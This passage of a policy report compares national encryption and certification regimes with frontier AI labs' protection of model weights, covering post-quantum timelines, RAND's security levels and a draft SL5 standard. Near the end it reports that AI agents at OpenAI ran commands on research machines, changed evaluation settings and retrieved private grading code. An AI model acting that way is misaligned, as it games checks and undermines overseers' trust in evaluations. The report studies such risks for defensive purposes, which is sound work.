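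The law forbids officials from demanding vendors' source code, which foreign companies have long worried about. But a laboratory may still need detailed design information to certify a product.

South Korea's module validation programme, KCMVP, resembles the American one because both draw on ISO/IEC 19790. The main difference is that KCMVP has traditionally required Korean ciphers such as ARIA and LEA where American products use AES. A FIPS certificate does not replace Korean validation.

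### Post-quantum dates and the split over hybrids

| Jurisdiction | Main dates | Preferred key establishment | Position on hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Plan by 2028, high-priority upgrades by 2031, everything by 2035 | ML-KEM-768 | Not required |
| European Union | Start by 2026, high-risk uses by 2030, medium-risk uses by 2035 | Left largely to member states | Recommended where feasible |
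| Germany | Very sensitive uses by 2030, no classical key agreement on its own by 2032 | ML-KEM-768 or 1024, FrodoKEM, Classic McEliece | Expected, except with hash-based signatures |
| France | Certification limits from 2027, no purchases without post-quantum protection after 2030 | ML-KEM-1024 preferred, ML-KEM-768 accepted | Encouraged |
| Canada | Plans by April 2026, high-priority systems by end of 2031, the rest by end of 2035 | Any size of ML-KEM | Allowed |
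| Australia | Plan by end of 2026, start on critical systems by end of 2028, finish by end of 2030 | ML-KEM-1024, with ML-KEM-768 allowed until 2030 | Allowed but not recommended |
| China | None found | National algorithms still in development | None found |
| South Korea | 2035 | National algorithms NTRU+ and SMAUG-T | None found |

The UK dates come from the NCSC, and Fraunhofer AISEC's *Developments in PQC* compares them with the EU's and Germany's. The Canadian dates come from the government notice and The Quantum Insider's *Canada Sets Timeline to Shield Government Systems from Quantum Threat* (2025). GovTech Review's *ACSC says to stay ahead of the quantum threat* gives Australia's interim milestones.

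These dates are not equally binding. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Sets 2035 Deadline for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* describes the UK timetable as guidance aimed mainly at large organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. France can put more pressure on vendors because it controls certification. Marchandon's *France to stop certifying products without quantum-safe encryption* reported that ANSSI will refuse to certify such products from 2027, a year before NIAP stops accepting new evaluations of them. ANSSI's own page describes post-quantum obligations for qualification from 2027 only as an aim.

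Australia has the earliest deadline for completing the move to post-quantum cryptography. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) recommends ending the use of RSA, Diffie-Hellman and elliptic curves by the end of 2030, a year before CNSA 2.0 becomes mandatory for US National Security Systems. ASD will also stop approving AES-128, ML-KEM-768 and ML-DSA-65 at that time, citing compatibility and ease of maintenance rather than a known weakness.

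The IPsec section of ASD's September 2026 edition, however, still tells agencies to establish keys with Diffie-Hellman or elliptic curves and does not mention ML-KEM. An agency could follow NSA's IPsec design, which starts with an elliptic curve and then adds ML-KEM-1024, but ASD discourages that kind of hybrid.

Canada sets a much lower minimum. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cryptographic algorithms for UNCLASSIFIED, PROTECTED A and PROTECTED B information* (2026) accepts all three sizes of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and every AES key size. It also recommends SLH-DSA, which the NSA excludes. Organisations should stop using RSA and elliptic curves without a post-quantum scheme by the end of 2035, so hybrids that combine the two can continue after that.

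Governments disagree about hybrids because they worry about different risks. ASD, like NSA, worries about the extra complexity. BSI worries that mathematical progress against post-quantum algorithms could come before a quantum computer does, so it wants hybrids now and suggests that later ones could combine two post-quantum schemes.

Such a combination helps most if the two schemes rely on different mathematics. Slides from BSI (2024) list FrodoKEM and Classic McEliece, as well as the planned use of ML-KEM. FrodoKEM might survive an attack that exploits the structure of ML-KEM's lattices, because its own lattices are unstructured. Classic McEliece relies on error-correcting codes and would probably survive even a general breakthrough against lattices.

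The drawback is key size. A Classic McEliece public key of the strength BSI wants is about half a megabyte, roughly 330 times the size of ML-KEM-1024's. A 100 Gb/s link could carry it in about 42 microseconds, but IKEv2 limits each part of a message to 64 kilobytes, so the key doesn't fit without a change to the protocol, though FrodoKEM's does. Given November's results on structured lattices, Germany's extra caution seems worth the larger keys for a few long-lived tunnels between sites.

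### Where mutual recognition stops

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) lets member countries accept each other's product evaluations. Before EUCC, recognition outside special fields such as smart cards typically stopped at level 4 within Europe and level 2 internationally, according to Viou (2026). If a European laboratory examined a gateway's source code at level 4, other CCRA members had to recognise only the level 2 part, which does not include source code. The arrangement also covers evaluations against collaborative profiles, such as the one for network devices.

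The EU and the other CCRA members do not yet have full mutual recognition. For now, according to ENISA, the other members accept EUCC certificates from public certification bodies that already take part in the arrangement. A certificate from a private body needs extra oversight by a national authority. EU countries in the CCRA still accept certificates issued under the arrangement elsewhere. The EUCC regulation sets conditions for recognising another country's certificates as equivalent. Such recognition would require an agreement with the EU itself.

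Recognition also leaves the choice of algorithms to each country, because the Common Criteria do not cover the strength of algorithms. NIAP can therefore require a foreign product to have a CNSA-only mode, and a certificate may give little indication of whether a product meets national cryptographic rules.

No agreement this broad covers cryptographic modules. The United States and Canada share one programme, and Australia chooses to accept its certificates, but a vendor selling to the Chinese and South Korean governments may need two more validations. Approvals for classified data are also mostly national. Products protecting EU classified information normally need a second evaluation by a qualified agency from another member state, in addition to national approval.

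### A US lab with a cluster in Frankfurt

Suppose a US lab leases a training cluster in Frankfurt and links it to its site in Virginia, with an IPsec gateway at each end. The gateways need government approval only if the link carries certain kinds of government data.

| Data on the link | What the gateways need |
|---|---|
| The lab's own weights and training data | No government approval |
| A US civilian agency's most sensitive unclassified data | Validated modules or their update streams, under FedRAMP |
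| Canadian Protected B data | Validated modules |
| Australian PROTECTED data | A Common Criteria evaluation against an endorsed profile, where a suitable product exists |
| German VS-NfD data | BSI approval |
| French "Restricted" data | ANSSI approval |
| US classified data | A registered CSfC design or Type 1 devices, in guarded space |

Even if the gateways are approved, a government might still restrict where its data can go. For example, an agency might accept the encryption but refuse to let a foreign company decrypt the data in another country.

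In the first case, German law would place more duties on the landlord than on the lab. The EU's NIS2 directive requires many data-centre operators to have a policy on cryptography, but it does not generally require their customers to buy approved encryptors.

The lab could choose key establishment that suits several governments, since NSA's IPsec design also fits Germany's preference for hybrids. Signatures are harder to reconcile because NSA's profile allows only ML-DSA-87, while BSI wants a classical signature alongside it. A private lab can pick either, but a vendor selling to both governments may have to support both configurations.

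Export rules apply even if the link carries no government data. The US Export Administration Regulations control strong encryption, but an exception called ENC covers most commercial products, often after the manufacturer submits them to the Commerce Department for classification. The exception is easier to use when a US company ships equipment to its own foreign subsidiary. The accelerators need separate export clearance, and Type 1 encryptors fall under the stricter rules for arms exports.

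A cluster in the Gulf could cause more trouble. License Exception ENC covers fewer exports of fast network encryptors when the user is a government body outside a list of allied countries. The list includes Germany and France but no Gulf states, so a lab leasing from a state-owned company would have to establish who counts as the user. For a cluster in Saudi Arabia, the lab should also check the national cryptographic standards, which set minimum requirements for algorithms at two levels of strength.

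France's import rules are unusual within Europe. Anyone may use encryption there, but importing or supplying it can require a prior declaration to ANSSI. Shipping the gateways out of the EU when the lease ends counts as an export of dual-use goods. A general EU authorisation covers most of these exports to the United States, but moving the gateways to the Gulf would probably need a separate licence.

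US export rules also give a private lab a reason to care about FIPS 140. Sending export-controlled, unclassified software or technology abroad does not count as an export if the lab encrypts it end to end and gives no third party the means to decrypt it. The lab has to use modules that comply with FIPS 140 or "equally or more effective" cryptography, and it cannot use the exemption to store the data in Russia or in countries under a US arms embargo. A lab could therefore keep encrypted backups of controlled weights in Frankfurt if only its staff in Virginia held the keys. The exemption would not cover training in Frankfurt, because the cluster has to decrypt the weights to use them.

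## How far short do frontier AI labs fall?

On paper, a frontier lab's training cluster falls short of nearly every regime, because nobody requires the lab to seek certificates for it and some of the hardware has no certificates. It is much harder to judge how well the labs encrypt their weights in practice. Anthropic has published an account of its security detailed enough to compare with the regimes, but the account mentions encryption only in passing.

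### What Anthropic says it does

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and in May 2025 it reported how it had implemented the third, ASL-3. Under ASL-3's security requirements, it aims to protect model weights from most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders. It does not aim to stop governments that target it specifically, employees working for those governments, or roughly ten other groups with similar resources.

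NSA intends CSfC and Type 1 devices to withstand attacks by foreign governments, so in 2025 Anthropic was not trying to give its weights the protection that classified data gets. This is the clearest shortfall on the public record, because the company states it openly.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that contained the standard, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. The aim may not have changed much. According to *responsible scaling policy v3*, a summary of the rewrite, Anthropic cites RAND's view that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" and will need help from the national security community.

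Anthropic says it added more than 100 controls for ASL-3. One requires employees who need access to weights to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The access expires automatically. Drive encryption has no comparable controls on access once the drive is unlocked.

Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to tighten them until an intruder would find it very hard to copy out a model before being detected. Tight limits are easier to set on a training network, where little data has to leave, than on servers that answer customers. Tokens are word fragments of about four bytes each, so a service that produces a million of them a second sends out 32 megabits of text a second. An intruder who could disguise weights as answers at that rate could remove a 2-terabyte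 model in less than six days.

Anthropic lists encryption among its network security measures, along with segmentation and hardening. It does not say which links it encrypts, which algorithms it uses, who holds the keys or whether any of the cryptographic modules has a FIPS 140-3 certificate.

Anthropic also reports several certifications that are easy to mistake for government ones. SOC 2 Type 2 is an auditor's report on whether a company's own controls worked over a period. ISO 27001 covers how a company manages information security, and CSA STAR Level 2 is an outside assessment for cloud services. A company can earn all three without using a validated cryptographic module. Anthropic adds that its programme incorporates standards from SP 800-53, but that catalogue does not by itself require validated modules.

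### What the cloud companies add

Anthropic rents much of its computing from Amazon and Google, so their encryption may matter as much as its own. Amazon says it encrypts all traffic between its data centres. Google says it encrypts data that leaves the physical boundaries it controls, and Microsoft says it uses MACsec encryption on the links between Azure data centres. All three also encrypt customers' stored data by default. A checkpoint in one of their ordinary storage services is therefore almost certainly encrypted on the drive and on the fibre between sites.

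These statements describe standard services, though, and a lab may train on a custom-built cluster with its own network and storage. The encryption they describe also offers little protection against the cloud company's own staff, some of whom may be able to use the keys. Anthropic requires its partners to have security controls equivalent to its own. Its examples include multi-factor authentication, audit logging and protection against insider threats, but not encryption, although it does not present the list as complete.

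### Anthropic against each requirement

The marks below compare Anthropic's May 2025 report, and its later announcement about quantum-resistant encryption, with the main requirements of the government regimes. The last column applies to any lab.

| Requirement | Anthropic's public position | Mark | Could a lab buy it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validated module | Names no module | Not stated | Yes for TLS software and some drives, apparently not for a 400 Gb/s network card |
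| Evaluated product | Names no product | Not stated | Yes for switches between sites, apparently not for server network cards |
| Quantum-resistant keys | Plans to migrate its own systems by the first half of 2027 | Partly stated | Yes for IPsec and TLS, and for MACsec with pre-shared keys |
| Two independent layers | Does not mention a second layer | Not stated | Yes between sites, with difficulty for thousands of drives |
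| Encrypted fabric | Encrypts some network traffic, without saying which | Partly stated | Yes on Ethernet, but without a certificate |
| Encryption at rest | Restricts where it stores data and destroys old media securely, but does not mention encrypting stored weights | Not stated | Yes |

Anthropic may well encrypt more than the table shows. "Not stated" means only that the measure is missing from the 2025 account, and nothing Anthropic has said contradicts any of the six requirements. Anthropic has also published more since then. Its February 2026 risk report has a section on notable security controls, and SiliconANGLE reported that a later edition ran to 186 pages. Anthropic redacts its public safety roadmap, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections.

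The marks can't rank Anthropic against its competitors. OpenAI has announced the same target for quantum-resistant encryption, so it would get the same mark in that row. It also described some of its weight security in 2024, saying that access to storage holding research weights needed approval from more than one person and that its research network allowed outbound traffic only to internet destinations chosen in advance. These controls resemble Anthropic's, which also do more to restrict access to the weights than to encrypt them.

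### Which gaps matter

Some of the evidence is missing only because labs have no legal duty to produce it. A lab that copied NSA's two-layer design for its fibre would have most of the protection an agency has, even though it can't register the link.

Encryption without a certificate is a more serious gap. An AI lab that turns on IPsec in its ConnectX-7 cards gets real protection against someone tapping the fabric. But no public certificate shows that a testing laboratory has checked how those cards handle keys and initialisation values, and NIST's early survey suggests that untested modules often contain flaws. A large AI lab could reduce this risk by paying for its own tests, which can be quicker than an official validation.

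The worst gaps are where weights are not encrypted at all. Accelerator memory is ordinarily unencrypted. The fabric is also unencrypted if the lab has left its cards' encryption off or bought cards without it, and Anthropic's 2025 account doesn't make clear whether either is true of its own cards.

An unencrypted fabric can still meet the government standard, because both classified networks and FedRAMP services can rely on physical protection instead. A lab that rents its cluster has a stronger reason to encrypt the fabric than an agency with its own guarded building, because the lab depends on guards and technicians who work for someone else.

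No lab could meet every requirement with products now on sale, mainly because server network cards lack the necessary certificates and listings. The labs did not cause this gap, but they and their cloud providers buy enough of these cards to press NVIDIA to get one certified.

In the meantime, a lab could encrypt its checkpoints before storing them and switch its IPsec and TLS connections to ML-KEM, because both steps need only software.

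### What outside assessors found

Outsiders have mostly judged the labs by their published policies. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo compared some of those policies with the five security levels defined in a RAND report he led. Google DeepMind planned to reach level 2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Nevo describes that level as enough to stop opportunistic professional hackers, but not crime syndicates or insiders. He found that OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

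This is good evidence of what the companies promised but weaker evidence of what they did. OpenAI had described specific controls the year before, so it evidently used measures it had not committed to keep. Google may likewise protect its weights better than its policy requires. Still, a company can drop a measure it has not committed to once it becomes inconvenient. According to Nevo, it might do so because it would suffer only part of the harm from a theft and could fall behind its competitors if it alone spent heavily on security.

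Nevo also concluded that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier models and defend them against the most capable states. This conclusion helped his argument for a government programme to build such a facility, but the hardware gaps described above also support it.

RAND's more recent work is slightly more favorable to the labs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) examines how to protect research ideas, which are harder to secure than weights. It draws on expert consultations and a literature review to set out what each level of protection would require. It suggests that most frontier developers "might already" be taking the measures at the lower levels, while some measures at the highest levels may be impossible without government help. The first claim is tentative, because the framework describes levels of protection and does not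 grade companies. The experts also rated bribery, recruitment and similar human threats as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level, and encrypting links and drives does little against these threats.

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online post, makes a more specific accusation about cloud companies' staff. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) promises less protection against insiders, which the post interprets as people who work at Anthropic. Under that reading, the exception does not cover Amazon or Google employees with access to the machines, so Anthropic has promised to keep its weights safe from them. The post doubts that Anthropic can do so.

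One possible defence is that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among the ten or so highly resourced groups that the policy leaves out. Someone at Anthropic instead said they thought the company was well protected against partners' employees who had physical access to the machines but no authorised access to weights. They added that they did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

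Neither the post nor the reply is based on an inspection of the machines, so the accusation remains unproven. But it raises the right question for encryption, which is whether any of the cloud companies' staff can use the keys or read accelerator memory.

### The delayed training run

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes him as wanting time to "improve the security guarding its model weights" and the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees off the teams that advance its models' capabilities.

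Only Anthropic's pretraining delay is tied to the security of weights. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that catch misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) conflates these decisions by describing the pretraining delay as a pause in releasing a model.

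It makes sense to improve weight security before a training run starts, because training produces checkpoints worth stealing well before the model is ready for release. An intruder already inside the network could take each checkpoint as it was saved.

Johnson lists two changes, outside evaluators with employee-like access and an experimental two-week wait before Anthropic uses frontier models to train future ones. He reports no encryption commitment attached to the wait. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation that cover risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and the pace of development, but none is specifically about encryption. Anthropic may have set targets for encrypting weights without publishing them.

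Six weeks is far too short to get new hardware certified, but Anthropic could use the time to tighten its outbound limits or change who holds keys. Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January, but the public has no stated target to judge that progress by.

### What the labs would have to disclose

Financial regulation probably won't provide the missing facts. Companies that sell shares must warn investors about material risks, as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) does in its risk factors section, and listed companies must describe in their annual reports how they manage cyber risk. Neither rule requires a company to say which links it encrypts.

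Governments publish a great deal about their own encryption, even though details can help attackers, which is the labs' best argument for silence. An intruder who knows the exact firmware version, for example, can work out which known flaws to try. Yet NIST names validated modules down to the firmware version, and NSA publishes the designs for protecting classified data while keeping its risk assessments secret. A lab could do something similar by publishing general answers and giving the exact versions and locations to an outside reviewer. Anthropic already has evaluators inside the company, and its policy provides for external review of its risk reports. Labs that sell to the US government through FedRAMP already list the modules that protect customers' data, so they could draw up the same list for weights.

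Three disclosures from each lab would be enough to fill in the table:

- **Certificates.** Which validated modules and evaluated products encrypt the weights, or a statement that none do.
- **Links.** Whether the lab encrypts weights inside the fabric, on the way to storage and between sites, with how many independent layers, and how the two ends of each link get their keys.
- **Storage.** Whether the lab encrypts every stored copy of the weights, and whether anyone at the cloud provider can use the keys.

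## Are these regimes the right benchmark for model weights?

Government encryption regimes are a good benchmark for securing links between AI sites and drives that leave a data centre, but a poor one for the security of weights as a whole, because they offer little protection against an intruder on a server that is using the weights. Two frameworks written for AI labs draw on these regimes but focus mostly on that threat.

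### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels (SLs), drawing on interviews with 32 experts. Each level specifies the attackers a system should withstand and the measures it would probably need, in addition to those for lower levels.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures for encryption and isolation | Independent layers of defence | Government benchmark |
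|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 128-bit encryption in storage and over untrusted networks | Not specified | None |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | 256-bit encryption in storage, with keys in a key management system | Not specified | None |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Separate machines for weights and keys, and software that makes copying hard | 2 | SP 800-171 |
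| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Encryption in use, and hardware limits on outbound data | 4 | FedRAMP High |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or tamper-proof devices that never release the weights | 8 | Top Secret, with extra controls for intelligence |

FIPS 140-3, NIAP and CSfC mostly check ordinary encryption of links and drives. RAND places that encryption in its first two security levels, SL1 and SL2, and doesn't ask for validated modules at either. From SL3 upwards, most of the new measures concern who can reach the weights while computers are using them, and how much data can leave.

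RAND also counts layers differently from NSA. NSA counts layers of encryption, while RAND counts whole defences, each of which has to protect the weights even if all the others fail. Two encryptors on a fibre are two layers against someone who taps it, but they do nothing against an intruder on a training server.

One SL5 measure is impossible to meet as written, because RAND wants the tamper-proof devices to conform to "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6" and the standard stops at Level 4. RAND adds that conforming may not be enough and that labs should consult national security agencies.

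The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND offers the levels as a rough guide and says they are not a compliance regime.

### The SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* turns the top level into specific requirements. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote the March 2026 draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former NSA cybersecurity director. A web edition, updated in June, has 43 controls. The assumed attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

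Like FedRAMP, the standard starts from SP 800-53, NIST's control catalogue, and specifies details the catalogue leaves open. The first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. Later versions will build on IL6, the Pentagon's cloud security level for Secret data.

A lab following the standard would develop and run its models on a network with no outside connections. The weights would stay in "weight enclaves" within that network, each in a single facility, where only tested and signed code could run. Three rules govern the data that moves:

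- **Between sites.** Traffic passes through at least two encryptors in series, from different suppliers. Each must use a module validated to FIPS 140-3 Level 3 or higher.
- **Out of an enclave.** Hardware caps the outbound speed so that copying the weights would take too long to be useful. The draft leaves the exact limit open.
- **Between accelerators.** The chips encrypt everything they send each other, including over short-range connections such as NVLink.

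The rule for links between sites follows NSA's two-layer design but has stricter physical requirements. Level 3 requires a strong enclosure, whereas NIAP's network-device profile requires no physical protection. The rule is looser about supplier diversity, because Thiergart and colleagues define different suppliers simply as different companies. NSA also wants different operating systems and cryptographic libraries, since products from two companies could otherwise share the same flaw. The encryptor rules also omit quantum-resistant algorithms, so a lab would have to add ML-KEM or pre-shared keys on its own initiative.

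The draft relies less on encrypted links than NSA does. Enclaves can't connect directly to each other, and any transfer too big for the outbound cap has to travel on encrypted physical media, so a 2-terabyte model would in effect go by courier. Couriers suit encrypted drives, because a drive is switched off and locked while it travels, but these rules may make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether even several validated encryptors in series could secure a long-distance link against a state.

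They also leave open whether Level 3 modules are enough or whether labs need Type 1 encryptors. They call Type 1 the higher standard and say it may be preferable if the government cooperates. The answer probably matters more for research code and results than for weights, which wouldn't cross these links in bulk.

### What the regimes get right

NSA designed its regimes to withstand foreign intelligence services, which few companies have had to do. RAND's use of government benchmarks at its upper levels suggests that its experts valued that experience. But agencies also rely on guarded buildings and security clearances, so their record doesn't show that encryption alone is enough. Even together, these measures can fail. One of RAND's examples is Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade.

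The regimes are also testable. A testing laboratory can change one bit in a frame and see whether the switch rejects it, whereas nobody has a comparable test for eight independent layers of defence. But an AI lab may concentrate too much on whatever has a test, and RAND warns that an overly prescriptive framework can distract an organisation from its own needs. The best answer is to test more things. At SL4, RAND recommends checking the isolation directly by placing software inside the protected system that constantly tries to reach the internet.

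NSA's independence rule may be the most useful thing to copy. Without such a rule, most companies would probably buy everything from one supplier because it is easier. But the rule covers only the two encryptors, which deliver readable data to the same server. A lab could apply the idea more widely by using different suppliers and administrators for its key service, its access controls and its limits on outbound data.

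### Where they fall short

The most serious objection is that the regimes assume that the machines at each end and the people who run them can be trusted. A full government authorisation does cover users and buildings as well as encryption. A private lab can copy much of that, but not the government's access to information about people. The SL5 draft includes a private version of the government's background form for employees and interviews for the most sensitive jobs, but Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against states. The machines are also a problem. In a talk titled *Security*, Thiergart said that labs sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own hardware, including laptops.

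A second complaint is that certification takes too long to keep up with AI hardware. The delay matters for the network fabric within a site, but much less for links between sites, where older certified encryptors are fast enough.

The regimes also do little to protect weights on running servers, where thieves are most likely to look. But someone who taps an unencrypted fibre can copy every checkpoint sent over it without logging in to anything. Encryption forces that thief to attack a server, where the lab might notice. RAND similarly argues that extra spending on one route to the weights does not make up for a gap in another. A lab therefore needs encryption but can't rely on it alone.

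### Three incidents from 2026

In October the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). The systems were for sales, HR and IT (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had seen some data, including Slack messages and pay details, but said they had not reached model weights or source code (AiSeek, 2026, *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours*).

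No encryption regime would have stopped this intrusion, because the agents exploited software that could already read the data. The patching and access rules in FedRAMP or SP 800-171 might have helped, but neither applies to a lab's own HR records. The SL5 design would not have kept Cathedral out of the business systems either, though it would have left no network path from those systems to the weights. Anthropic's existing separation may have worked the same way, or Cathedral may not have tried to go beyond the business systems.

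*AI #195* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of how, on 19 July, five of its agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Encrypted links and drives would have made no difference, because the agents were running commands on the machines themselves. The closest government remedy is the rule in SP 800-53 that each user and program should have only the access it needs.

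The SL5 draft would confine experiments that AI models run and ban interactive coding inside weight enclaves. Under these rules, the agents could not have run new commands next to the weights, but they might still have reached grading code elsewhere on the network. Thiergart and colleagues leave measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI to later versions. The separate *SL5 Control Catalog* lists an optional set of controls called "AI as Insider Threat".

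TechSpot (2026) reported in *OpenAI employee arrested* that in October the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The main risk was to ideas, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a brief conversation can give some ideas away.

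Encryption can't protect a conversation from a microphone in the room. The SL5 draft adapts the relevant government rules, ICD 705, which cover rooms that hold intelligence secrets. It bans microphones and wireless devices from protected areas, and RAND recommends routine sweeps for unauthorised devices from SL3 upwards. These measures could have prevented the alleged recording only if OpenAI had treated the conference room as a protected area. RAND suggests monthly sweeps, which might have found the device too late.

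None of the three incidents was a failure of encryption, but they are a biased sample because the public only hears about attacks that someone detects. A tapped fibre might go unnoticed for years.

### Other yardsticks

Limiting how much data can leave a system slows theft over the network, whether by a hacker, an employee or an AI agent. For SL4, RAND suggests using hardware to limit a protected system's yearly output to a small fraction of the weights' size, such as 5%. For a 2-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 25 kilobits a second. A thief could shrink the model by keeping only 4 bits of each 16-bit weight, which RAND says still gives decent performance, but copying the remaining 500 gigabytes would take five years.

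The same cap would let the system send only about 800 tokens a second to customers, when a popular service might need a million. A lab could run many capped systems, but an intruder who controlled several could take a different part of the model from each. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits were very useful and imposed little burden, or were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work. The limits seem well suited to training clusters, where little data has to leave, but they seem likely to disrupt services open to the public.

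The SL5 standard avoids this conflict by focusing on models that a lab uses internally, for example to automate its research. If the lab also sold the same model to the public, it would need another copy outside the SL5 Network, and a thief could try to steal that copy.

Attested confidential computing protects weights while an accelerator is using them:

1. The accelerator starts up with signed firmware and records what it has loaded.
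2. It signs that record with a key built in during manufacture. This proof is called an attestation.
3. A key service checks the attestation and sends the key for the weights in a form that only that accelerator can unwrap.
4. The accelerator decrypts the weights in memory that the rest of the server can't read.

An intruder who controlled the server, or a cloud company's administrator, would then see only encrypted weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step, although in 2024 RAND thought it was not ready for production. The protection is still incomplete. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on a protected area of the server's main processor to isolate their memory, and commercial designs don't try to resist physical attacks. An attacker might also leak the weights by combining several approved operations.

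| Yardstick | Threats it covers best | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government encryption regimes | Tapped links, stolen and discarded drives | Low between sites, prohibitive across a fabric with Type 1 devices | Ready for links between sites |
| SL5 standard | State attacks by network, break-in or insider | Very high, with major limits on how staff work | Early draft, aimed at 2028 or 2029 |
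| Attested confidential computing | Compromised servers and cloud administrators | New software, and probably some loss of speed | Partly available |
| Outbound limits | Bulk copying over the network | Cheap equipment, but severe limits on public services | Ready for training clusters |

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would need tens of billions of dollars and government support. They may also come too late. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology says that unless something changes, labs will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research.

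NIST is writing SP 800-53 overlays for AI. An outline from NIST (2026) assumes that organisations already have the SP 800-53 moderate baseline in place, which is a much lower starting point than IL6. The overlays may suit ordinary companies that use AI, but they are unlikely to be enough for a lab facing state attackers.

A lab would do best to combine several of these measures. Attestation would control which machines can decrypt the weights, and a limit on outbound data would slow a thief who got past that check.

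### Following the principles without the certificates

A lab can adopt most of the regimes' ideas without official approval. RAND asks for protection equivalent to FedRAMP High at SL4 and to Top Secret rules at SL5, but says neither requires government accreditation. Under the SL5 draft, a company's own security chief can approve its buildings, although Thiergart and colleagues question how much assurance that gives.

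| Principle | How a lab could follow it | Should it insist on a certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent layers | Use different manufacturers, operating systems and cryptographic libraries | No, because private labs can't register with CSfC |
| Tested cryptography | Buy validated modules, or pay a laboratory to test unvalidated ones | Yes for encryptors between sites and devices that hold master keys |
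| Control of keys | Keep keys away from the data and require two people for unusual requests | Only for the device that stores the keys |
| Regular review | Have outsiders inspect the actual installation every year | No, because a product certificate doesn't cover the installation |

The SL5 draft's requirement for validated encryptors between sites makes sense, because a buyer can't tell from the outside whether an encryptor generates predictable keys. But requiring validation for every network card in the fabric could leave that traffic unencrypted while a lab waits for a certificate.

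The SL5 draft also needs an exception for urgent security fixes, such as FedRAMP's allowance for patched versions of validated modules.
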